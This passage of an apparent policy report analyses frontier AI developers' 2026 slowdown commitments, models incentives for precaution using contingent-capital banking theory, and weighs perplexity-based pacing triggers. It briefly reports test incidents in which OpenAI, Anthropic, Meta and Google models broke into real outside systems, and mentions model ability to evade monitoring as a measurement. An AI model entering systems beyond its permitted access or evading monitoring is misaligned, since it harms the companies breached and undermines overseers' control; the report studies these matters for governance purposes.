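The wording of the three replies is better evidence of influence, because all of them referred to Amodei or the essay. The essay probably mattered most for Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. It seems to have mattered less for Altman, who had already talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August. The essay may have affected the timing of Altman's public comments more than his views.

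The four companies were also under the same pressures. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI. Members of Congress were calling for action less than two months before the midterm elections. Berkowitz suggests that the industry may have wanted to limit itself before others imposed harsher limits. These shared pressures could have produced several endorsements without any company's leader influencing another's.

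### The incidents behind the slowdown

The most important shared influence was a run of security incidents in the summer of 2026. During tests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported incidents involving Meta's and Google's models.

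There is no sign that one company's incident caused another's. Each incident involved the company's own models, and the most likely common cause is that models became good at hacking before developers learned to contain them. The incidents therefore look more like a common shock than a cascade, although the shock came from the companies' own work rather than a single outside event.

Reactions to the incidents spread from one company to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of models with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

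Depositors make a similar inference in Chan and van Wijnbergen's model, but there the bad news about one bank puts a second bank in more danger. The news from OpenAI instead gave Amodei an argument for more care at every company. It is hard to say how much the news changed his mind, because Anthropic had had incidents of its own.

### What the four companies did next

Amodei proposed three steps. The first, which was the only one Anthropic could take by itself, was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but parts of that would be legally difficult without government support. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments.

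| Company | Main steps after 12 September | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | gave outside evaluators employee-like access, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and promised to try a 14-day waiting period for new models | its own proposals |
| OpenAI | stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time | a security incident |
| OpenAI | signed agreements with four outside evaluators | partly Anthropic's example |
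| Google DeepMind | through Google, agreed to an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December | an agreement with the White House |
| SpaceXAI | through SpaceX, agreed to the same measures | an agreement with the White House |

The clearest case of one developer following another concerns the evaluators. ABC News reports that Altman called Anthropic's plan a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. In mid-November, OpenAI announced the four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

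OpenAI's halt to training began on 20 September, eight days after Altman's endorsement, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which carries machine-written summaries of a story in The Verge. A security incident prompted the halt, so OpenAI might well have stopped without the events of 12 September, though the dates alone might suggest that it was keeping its word.

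The evidence for Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI is thinner. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists Google and SpaceX among six companies that agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors. These measures implement a 29 September accord with the White House, so they are little evidence of whether either company was responding to Anthropic. Hiring auditors also does not slow development, though it may make a slowdown easier to verify.

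Estimates of what Anthropic's delay achieves differ widely. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given how close together the leading companies are. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thought this estimate slightly too low. The forecast assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Both assessments could be right, because a delay can set a company back against its rivals while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

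The waiting period may have a larger effect. During it, Anthropic would not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

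Competition with China limits how long a slowdown among American companies could last. Amodei argued that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead, which he said is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On this view, even if every American developer slowed down, the total delay would have to be shorter than a year unless China joined in. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an international agreement.

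On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, with adequate safeguards required at each stage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI reasoned that a company holding back alone can lose ground, while under shared rules each company would know what its rivals have to do. Anthropic had cited much the same problem as its reason for dropping the pause commitment in February. By November, both companies were using it to argue for common limits.

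### Staff, customers and money

Competition for staff can push developers to be more careful. In the November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The account is specific and plausible, but Amodei heads the company that it reflects well on, and he names no rival or practice.

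Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but notes that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic draws other companies into the race to build the most powerful AI by competing in it. One developer could therefore encourage its rivals both to adopt better protections and to move faster.

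Customers could have the opposite effect from recruits, by giving a developer more reason to loosen its commitments. If it delays a model, some customers may buy from a rival, which can spend the revenue on further development. OpenAI has described its pause in training as a competitive disadvantage, but has not shown that customers left because of it. A delay may also lose a developer little business when computing capacity is scarce. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it could not serve everyone. Losing a few customers does little harm to a company that is already turning others away, and rivals with the same shortage cannot take many.

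Large financial obligations could make a long delay much harder. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That would cover about 9 percent of the commitments.

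These commitments differ from a bank's debts because Anthropic will receive computing capacity in return and can earn money from it. But a company that has promised to buy so much capacity needs its revenue to keep growing, which limits how long it can hold back its best products.

A financial problem at one developer could hurt or help others through the suppliers they share, whereas when a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money. If Anthropic cut its spending, a supplier might build less computing capacity for everyone. It might also sell the unused capacity to Anthropic's rivals, who could then move faster. Google could be affected in several ways at once, because it competes with Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and owns part of it.

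| Possible link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay led other leaders to endorse a slowdown | documented in their replies, but they may have been ready to speak anyway |
| Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators led OpenAI to adopt one | documented by Altman's promise and OpenAI's later agreements |
| OpenAI's security incident led Amodei to call for a slowdown | documented as one of the stated reasons |
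| Rivals' expected behaviour led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment | documented as a stated reason, though no rival had yet behaved that way |
| Anthropic's revision led others to weaken their policies | inferred |
| Recruits' preferences led rivals to adopt safety practices | Amodei's account only |
| Lost customers put pressure on a developer to loosen | inferred |
| Anthropic's spending commitments affect its safety decisions or its rivals' | the commitments are documented, their effects inferred |

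## Does advance discipline survive when conversions spread among AI developers?

In a simple model where conversions spread, a developer still has enough reason to be careful if it has one rival, but not if it has two. The result depends on how much developers lose from a shared pause and whether they get into trouble independently. Economists have studied similar questions for banks, and researchers have modeled races between AI developers since 2013. Nobody appears to have published a study that applies contingent capital, the class of instruments that includes CoCos, to AI governance.

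The closest work, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, including capital buffers and the plans that large banks write for their own closure, but not contingent capital. One of the six would tighten safety requirements for the major developers when capabilities across the industry advance quickly. A careful developer's duties could then grow because of its rivals' progress, so the design would spread conversions on purpose. Mehta also points out three limits of the comparison with banks: an AI developer has no balance sheet of capabilities to audit, no market continuously reprices its risk, and no lender of last resort can step in if its safeguards fail.

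AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds on which each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. The surcharge would reward care continuously rather than at a trigger. Kaal's *Initial Reflections on the Possible Application of Contingent Capital in Corporate Governance* (2012) extended contingent capital beyond bank regulation, but it appeared eleven years before the first AI safety framework.

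### What care is worth when one trigger stops everyone

Suppose a developer has promised to pause if one of its models reaches a dangerous capability before the matching protections are ready. Preparing early costs 15 and cuts the chance of triggering the pause from 0.4 to 0.2. A pause costs 100. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If the pause depends only on the developer's own conduct, preparing saves it an average of (0.4 − 0.2) × 100 = 20. This is more than the 15 it spends, so it prepares, much as the prospect of dilution can make a bank's owners careful.

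Now suppose that when any developer hits its trigger, all must pause. A government might halt the whole industry after one company's failure, or the developers might have agreed to stop together. Each rival is careful and independently has a 0.2 chance of hitting its trigger. With one rival, the developer has a 0.2 chance of having to pause whatever it does. Its own care matters only if the rival doesn't hit its trigger, which has a 0.8 chance, so the gain from care falls to 16. With *n* developers, the gain is 0.2 × 0.8<sup>*n*−1</sup> × 100.

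| Developers | Chance that no rival hits its trigger | Gain to one developer from its own care | Gain to all developers from that one's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 12.8 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 8.2 | 41.0 |

Since care costs 15, firms lose their incentive to be careful once the third arrives, even though one firm's care is now worth 38.4 to the three together. Each firm can expect to lose 63.8, including the cost of care, if all three are careful, and 78.4 if none is. Yet each does better by skipping care, whatever the other two do.

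Discipline is fragile even with two developers, because the gain of 16 assumes that the rival is careful. A careless rival has a 0.4 chance of hitting its trigger, which reduces the gain to 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12. Each developer therefore prepares only if it expects the other to prepare. Both outcomes are stable, but each developer's expected loss is 51 when both are careful and 64 when both are careless.

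The assumption that every conversion spreads is extreme. With three firms, care is still worthwhile for a developer as long as fewer than about two thirds of its rivals' conversions spread to it. That limit falls to about one third with five firms and about 13 percent with twelve, the number of companies with safety frameworks by GovAI's count.

The events of 2026 suggest that the true share is low so far. Developers copied one another's public statements and arrangements for outside evaluators, but no developer's pause clearly forced a rival to pause. The model would be more relevant if laws or agreements tied the developers together.

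### The cost of pausing together

A pause hurts a developer mainly because rivals move ahead. If all developers pause at once, none falls behind, and the loss to each might be only 30. With two developers, the gain from care is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8, so a single rival is enough to remove the incentive to take care.

A shared pause could also cost more than a solitary one, for example if a government kept the whole industry shut long after a single developer would have resumed. If the shared pause costs 200, taking care is still worth 16.4 with five developers, and the incentive to take care disappears only with six.

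Industry leaders have spoken as if a shared pause would hurt them less than pausing alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Both were talking about a pause they would choose, and one forced on them by a rival's failure might be less welcome. But if a shared pause would hurt developers little, it would be easy to accept and a poor deterrent. The public would still benefit, because dangerous work would stop with little loss.

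Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer found a related weakness in bank rescues in *Too Many to Fail* (2007). A healthy bank can buy a single failed bank, but when many fail at once there are too few healthy buyers, so the authorities find it best to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Banks that foresee this have a reason to make similar investments, so that if they fail, they fail together. This incentive is strongest for small banks, which could not count on a rescue if they failed alone.

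Developers could face the same temptation if pauses did not spread but did less harm to each developer when rivals paused too. Suppose two careful developers each have a 20% chance of triggering a pause, and each loses 100 by pausing alone or 30 by pausing at the same time as the other. Each can expect to lose 17.2 if their triggers are independent, but only 6 if their triggers always coincide. A developer would therefore gain by being more like its rival, for instance by using the same safety methods with the same flaws. Developers have ordinary reasons to use similar methods, and nothing suggests that they do so in order to pause together.

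Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole's *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012) explains how such risk-taking by some banks can make it more attractive to others. A central bank can help troubled banks by cutting interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for all banks, but it will do this only if enough of them are in trouble. When most banks take the risk, a cautious bank gives up profit to protect itself against a crisis in which the central bank will help everyone anyway.

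A government could create the same pattern in AI by relaxing safety duties across the industry when several leading developers turned out to be unprepared. The firms that had spent least on preparation would gain most. In the precaution model, this would reduce the cost of conversion just when many firms had been careless, adding to the drop from 16 to 12 that a careless rival already causes.

### When the same shock hits everyone

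Adding a third firm ends the incentive partly because the developers' troubles are independent in the model, so each extra firm adds a new way for things to go wrong. Suppose instead that the danger comes from a common shock, such as a new technique that makes every developer's models more capable. The shock has a 0.2 chance of being severe and catching every developer unprepared, and a 0.2 chance of being mild and catching only careless ones.

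If all the rivals are careful, a developer's own care prevents a pause whenever the shock is mild, and it gains the full 20 however many rivals it has. But if even one rival is careless, a mild shock makes everyone pause anyway, and the others gain nothing from their care. When shocks are common to all developers, discipline can survive in a large industry, but only if every developer is careful.

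*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race with this structure. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and looser restrictions make it more powerful. A catastrophe follows if any player exceeds a safe limit that nobody knows in advance, so the risk depends only on the least careful player. In any stable outcome where the players do not randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, because a player who is stricter than the rest gives up power without making anyone safer. The player who most wants to win determines how strict the group can be, and it is always stable for everyone to be completely reckless.

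Similarity between firms' AI systems can also affect when they release them. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each decide whether to release a system now or test it for another period. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market if its system turns out to be safe. The more alike the two systems are, the more often both are safe or both unsafe, and the more likely the firms are to rush. However, when the systems are alike and private tests are unreliable, a firm may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's experience. Such learning could make a developer more careful out of self-interest, but the precaution model does not include it.

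### Rivals with a reason to watch one another

Spreading losses may also strengthen discipline. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole argued in *Interbank Lending and Systemic Risk* (1996) that banks that lend to one another have a reason to monitor their borrowers, because they lose money if a borrower fails. That reason disappears if they expect the government to cover the loss.

In the precaution model with three developers, care costs a firm 15 and saves it 12.8, but it also saves each of the other two 12.8. Its rivals would gain by covering the 2.2 shortfall or by pressing the firm to prepare. If conversions did not spread, they would gain nothing from the firm's care and might be glad to see it pause. Spreading therefore weakens a developer's own incentive to take care but gives its rivals a reason to pay towards that care or press for it.

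It is harder to see how AI developers would do this. A bank can examine a borrower's accounts and refuse to lend, but a developer cannot choose its rivals or inspect their unreleased models. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI let in during 2026 could provide some of this information. Sharing safety techniques may be easier still. A technique that cut the cost of care from 15 to 12 would make care worthwhile again for all three firms.

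### Races in which care costs ground

In the precaution model, the cost of care is fixed at 15. In a race between developers, taking care may also let a rival get ahead, in which case the cost depends on what rivals do.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early formal model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a skill level between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

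If no team knows anyone's skill, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so each team has less reason to be careful as the number of teams grows.

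If each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can make the race safer when *μ* is large, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only teams with little skill take risks in this version, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to have little skill. When *μ* is small, extra teams make the race more dangerous here too.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the more pessimistic conclusion. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (University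 of Chicago Harris School, 2026).

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two forces. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, as in the precaution model, and each wants the commercial prize for being ahead. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total danger before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule for three labs, the required reduction is 0.25 percent. With shared danger but no prize for speed, it is 0.75 percent, and with both shared danger and a prize, it is 8.3 percent.

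| Case in Gan's model with three labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Common rule | 6% |
| Labs bear only part of the danger, no prize for speed | 12% |
| Labs bear all the danger they create, with a prize for speed | 33% |
| Both forces | 75% |

Each force does far more damage when the other is present. If this is right, the precaution model is too optimistic, because it includes only the first force. A developer that loses ground by preparing may decide that care is not worthwhile, even when it has only one rival.

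Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the prize so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the strength of competition is an assumption of the model.

The models also differ on how adding competitors affects the chance of catastrophe, which is shown in the table. The figures for Armstrong and colleagues follow from their formulas with *e* = 1.

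| Model | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, nobody knows any team's skill, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, each knows its own skill, *μ* = 10 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Gan | 53% | 75% | 81% |

Polborn finds that two competitors are the worst case, because in a larger field a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins. This holds if the players fear the catastrophe more than they value winning. Once they value winning more, three players are more reckless than two by Polborn's formula. So the precaution model's finding that discipline fails at the third firm is not a general law. The more robust result is that a developer takes too little care when it bears only part of the harm from its carelessness.

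In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop and can respond to each other over time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is stable but a permanent slowdown to the pace of safety knowledge is not. The reverse is true when the risk is high. In between, both are stable, like the careful and careless outcomes with two developers in the precaution model.

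In one of their examples from the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a value of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. A loss of only about 1.5 percent is enough to stop the firm from slowing down first.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that carelessness spreads in this way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Their unsafe choices reflected the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only their own taste for risk. However, each participant bore only their own risk, so the experiment did not test what people do when one player's failure harms the other.

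### When a rival's lapse lifts the duty

A rival can also weaken discipline by dropping its own protections, if a competitor clause then releases the developer from its duty. Suppose each rival has a 0.2 chance of dropping its protections, any such lapse cancels the duty completely, and pauses do not spread. The developer's care then matters only if no rival lapses, so the gain is again 16 with two developers and 12.8 with three.

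The arithmetic is the same when lapses spread as when conversions spread, but the outcome is more dangerous because an unprepared developer may carry on instead of having to stop. With two rivals, a careless developer would reach the dangerous capability unprepared and continue anyway about 14 percent of the time.

The prospect of loosening also weakens advance discipline. A developer decides whether to prepare long before it knows whether a rival will lapse, so the possibility of a lapse is enough to reduce the penalty it expects. With two developers, taking care stops being worthwhile once the chance of a lapse exceeds 25 percent, even if no lapse ever happens. Anthropic was reacting to this kind of possibility when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 because of what it expected rivals to do.

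If the same rival might either hit its trigger or lapse, each with a probability of 0.2, the developer's own care matters with a probability of only 0.6. The gain from that care falls to 12, and advance discipline fails even with just two firms.

A partial release, such as OpenAI's clause allows, does less harm than a full one. If a lapse reduces the cost of the remaining duty from 100 to 40 instead of to zero, care is worth about 15.7 with three developers, still slightly more than it costs. Adding a fourth developer removes the incentive.

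The penalty also depends on who decides whether a rival's protections are inadequate. Under most competitor clauses, the developer that invokes one makes this decision itself, and a developer close to an expensive pause would benefit from finding its rival's protections inadequate.

### Are conditional promises the only ones firms will keep?

Promising without conditions could solve this problem, but an unconditional promise deters carelessness only if the developer expects to keep it. If there is only an even chance that the developer would pause, the expected gain from care is 10, too little to justify spending 15. On these numbers, the chance must be at least 75 percent for an unconditional promise to encourage any care. A conditional promise that the developer would certainly keep, unless its one rival lapsed, gives a gain of 16, which is enough to justify the spending.

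GovAI's argument for openly dropping the pause commitment rests on similar reasoning. The argument is stronger if competition would make a developer break its word than if the developer merely finds the promise inconvenient, but outsiders cannot easily tell which is the case.

Conditional commitments can also deter rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, two firms can keep to a safe pace because each will race if the other does, as long as both prefer lasting restraint to an all-out race. A firm that promised to hold back whatever happened would remove that threat and leave its rival free to take the lead. A release clause therefore has a legitimate use, provided the rival wants to avoid a race.

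The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to firms that keep new capabilities hidden until release. When risk is in a middle range, restraint survives only if the delay before release is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival notices. Developers already use unreleased models internally, so this is a serious weakness of promises that depend on rivals' conduct.

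Whether a firm stops also depends on whether it trusts its rival to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that will never stop. If both think this likely, every stable outcome ends in disaster. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop has more reason to wait for the rival to go first. Firms that have promised to stop only after others do could all end up waiting for one another.

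The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that companies can adopt if-then commitments without agreeing that major risks are imminent, as long as they agree that certain protections would be necessary if certain situations arose. This supports making a duty depend on a model's capability, which postpones the duty until the danger appears. It does not support a competitor clause, which can remove the duty after the danger has appeared.

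Unconditional restraint may also persuade rivals to slow down. According to the Harris School's account of work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down in response to a credible commitment to caution. But Gan finds that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize for leading is large compared with what each lab would earn anyway. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times those earnings, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

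An unconditional promise is therefore most likely to work when a developer has one close rival. Amodei describes the leading American developers as only a few months apart, and that group includes at least four companies. In such a field, a conditional promise is probably more believable, but it will encourage care only if rivals are unlikely to lapse or if a rival's lapse removes only part of the developer's duty.

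## Which trigger designs limit cascades and keep the penalty?

A developer with several close rivals has less incentive to prepare when those rivals' failures can stop its work or their lapses can cancel its duties. A better trigger might restore some of that incentive, depending on five design choices: how large each step is, whether a duty depends on the state of the whole industry, who takes the measurement, who can change the terms, and what firms disclose about their dependence on one another.

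### Smaller steps

Flannery wanted CoCos to convert only enough to bring a bank's equity back to a target, as McDonald explains in *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger* (2011). Gradual conversion avoids the loops that can leave a network without consistent values, but it does not stop losses from spreading. In Calice and colleagues' simulation, each bank converts only what it needs to, yet a large enough loss still reaches all 50 banks.

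OpenAI's High and Critical levels are a two-step version for AI, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a longer series on 30 November 2026. Their proposal, quoted by Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh,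 but the limits cannot constrain developers until they have a number and someone to check them.

When steps are small, a developer gains less by denying that it has reached one, but the penalty at each step is also small. In the earlier precaution example, care costs 15 and lowers the chance of triggering the duty by 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if the duty costs at least 75. If the first step costs 30, care saves the developer an expected 6, which is less than the 15 it costs. The developer will take precautions only if it expects expensive steps to follow.

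### Waiting until the whole system is in trouble

Under the two-part trigger described at the start, McDonald's bonds convert only if a bank's shares fall below 50 while an index of financial firms is below 90, both having started at 100. If one bank does badly while the industry prospers, its bonds don't convert, and it must raise money or fail as it would with ordinary debt. McDonald intends this, because relief in every circumstance would weaken the fear of failure that makes owners careful.

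The index condition therefore prevents conversions that the system does not need, but it makes the others happen together, because every bank already below its own trigger converts when the shared index meets the condition. The prices below are invented.

| | Index | Bank A's shares | Bank B's shares | Bank C's shares | Converts if only its own price counts | Converts under McDonald's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
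| March | 110 | 48 | 70 | 85 | A | none |
| June | 100 | 40 | 49 | 75 | B | none |
| September | 89 | 20 | 35 | 48 | C | A, B and C |

The delay costs bondholders money. Each $1,000 bond becomes 20 shares, a number fixed at issue. If conversion does not move the share price, bank A's bondholders would get shares worth $960 per bond in March but only $400 in September. An investor with one bond from each bank would lose $100 over six months if only the banks' own prices counted, compared with $940 on a single day under McDonald's rule. If the investor is another bank, a loss like that could push it towards its own trigger.

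The original owners gain what the bondholders lose, because bank A cancels a debt of $1,000 with shares worth $400. Owners therefore face failure if their bank gets into trouble alone, but they get cheap debt relief if all the other banks are in trouble too. This is much like the incentive for banks to fail together that Acharya and Yorulmazer found in bank rescues.

An index can also fall because of the losses it should screen out. Calice and colleagues' 50 banks each start with equity of 1. If share prices followed equity, a loss of 5 at a single bank would cut the index to 90 once the loss had spread. General conversion in their fully connected network begins at a loss of 12, so McDonald's index condition would already be met and would not prevent any of those conversions. An index trigger of 70 would delay conversions until the loss reached 15. McDonald describes a related loop at a bank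 so large that its failure would drag down the index. If investors expect conversion to save the bank, the index stays up and the bonds do not convert, but if they expect no conversion, the index falls and the bonds convert.

Anthropic's clauses about highly capable models already apply only when two conditions are met: Anthropic has an advanced model, and its rivals are in a particular situation. Mehta's proposal to tighten requirements when the whole industry advances quickly would add an external, system-wide condition.

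A more serious objection to an industry-wide condition for AI is that one developer's model can do great harm however careful its rivals are, whereas regulators may accept one bank's failure while the others are healthy. Basic protections, such as secure storage of a model's weights, should therefore depend on the developer's own model alone. An industry-wide condition suits a pause better, because a developer loses less ground to rivals if they all stop together.

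That same feature makes the pause a weak deterrent. Suppose the developer in the precaution example has two careful rivals and must pause only if it hits its trigger and at least one of them does too. There is a 36 percent chance that at least one rival hits its trigger, so the gain from the developer's own care falls from 20 to 7.2. If the developer loses 30 instead of 100 when it pauses alongside a rival, the gain is only about 2. Developers that paused at the same time would also all want the same few outside evaluators in the same weeks.

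### Can perplexity serve as the trigger?

McDonald chose market prices as the trigger so that neither a bank's accounts nor a hesitant regulator could delay a conversion. An AI model's capability has no market price. OpenAI suggests using perplexity instead, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of writing.

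The model predicts text one small piece at a time, assigning probabilities to what might come next. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely options.

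In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

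The most basic problem with a trigger based on loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Banks' capital ratios had a similar weakness in 2008, when they barely differed between the banks that were about to fail and the rest.

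Two other analyses suggest how much progress a cap would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4 might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built until late 2025, except the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would bind more now. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov finds that open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity improved on a general capability index 52 percent as fast as the best such models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

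Kaplan's next objection is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once but might miss subtler ones, and it could sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating. A developer near its limit would want to look weak, whereas bank managers have reason to manipulate a ratio to look strong.

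Kaplan's third point is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which models practise) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues raise another problem that matters for cascades. Under a cap, researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If one company then broke the cap, it could use the accumulated methods to advance very quickly, and others could steal or copy them. The longer the cap had held, the more a single defection would threaten the company's rivals. Larsen and colleagues say nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, and they would also limit research on pretraining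 methods.

They still support the cap, because it would buy time and developers could improve the standard later. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems the better trigger, since cheating on one measure would not be enough to avoid it. But assessing the added measures takes more judgement than reading a loss figure, so it matters a lot who does the assessing.

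### Who checks the developer's figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is far from an outside measurement.

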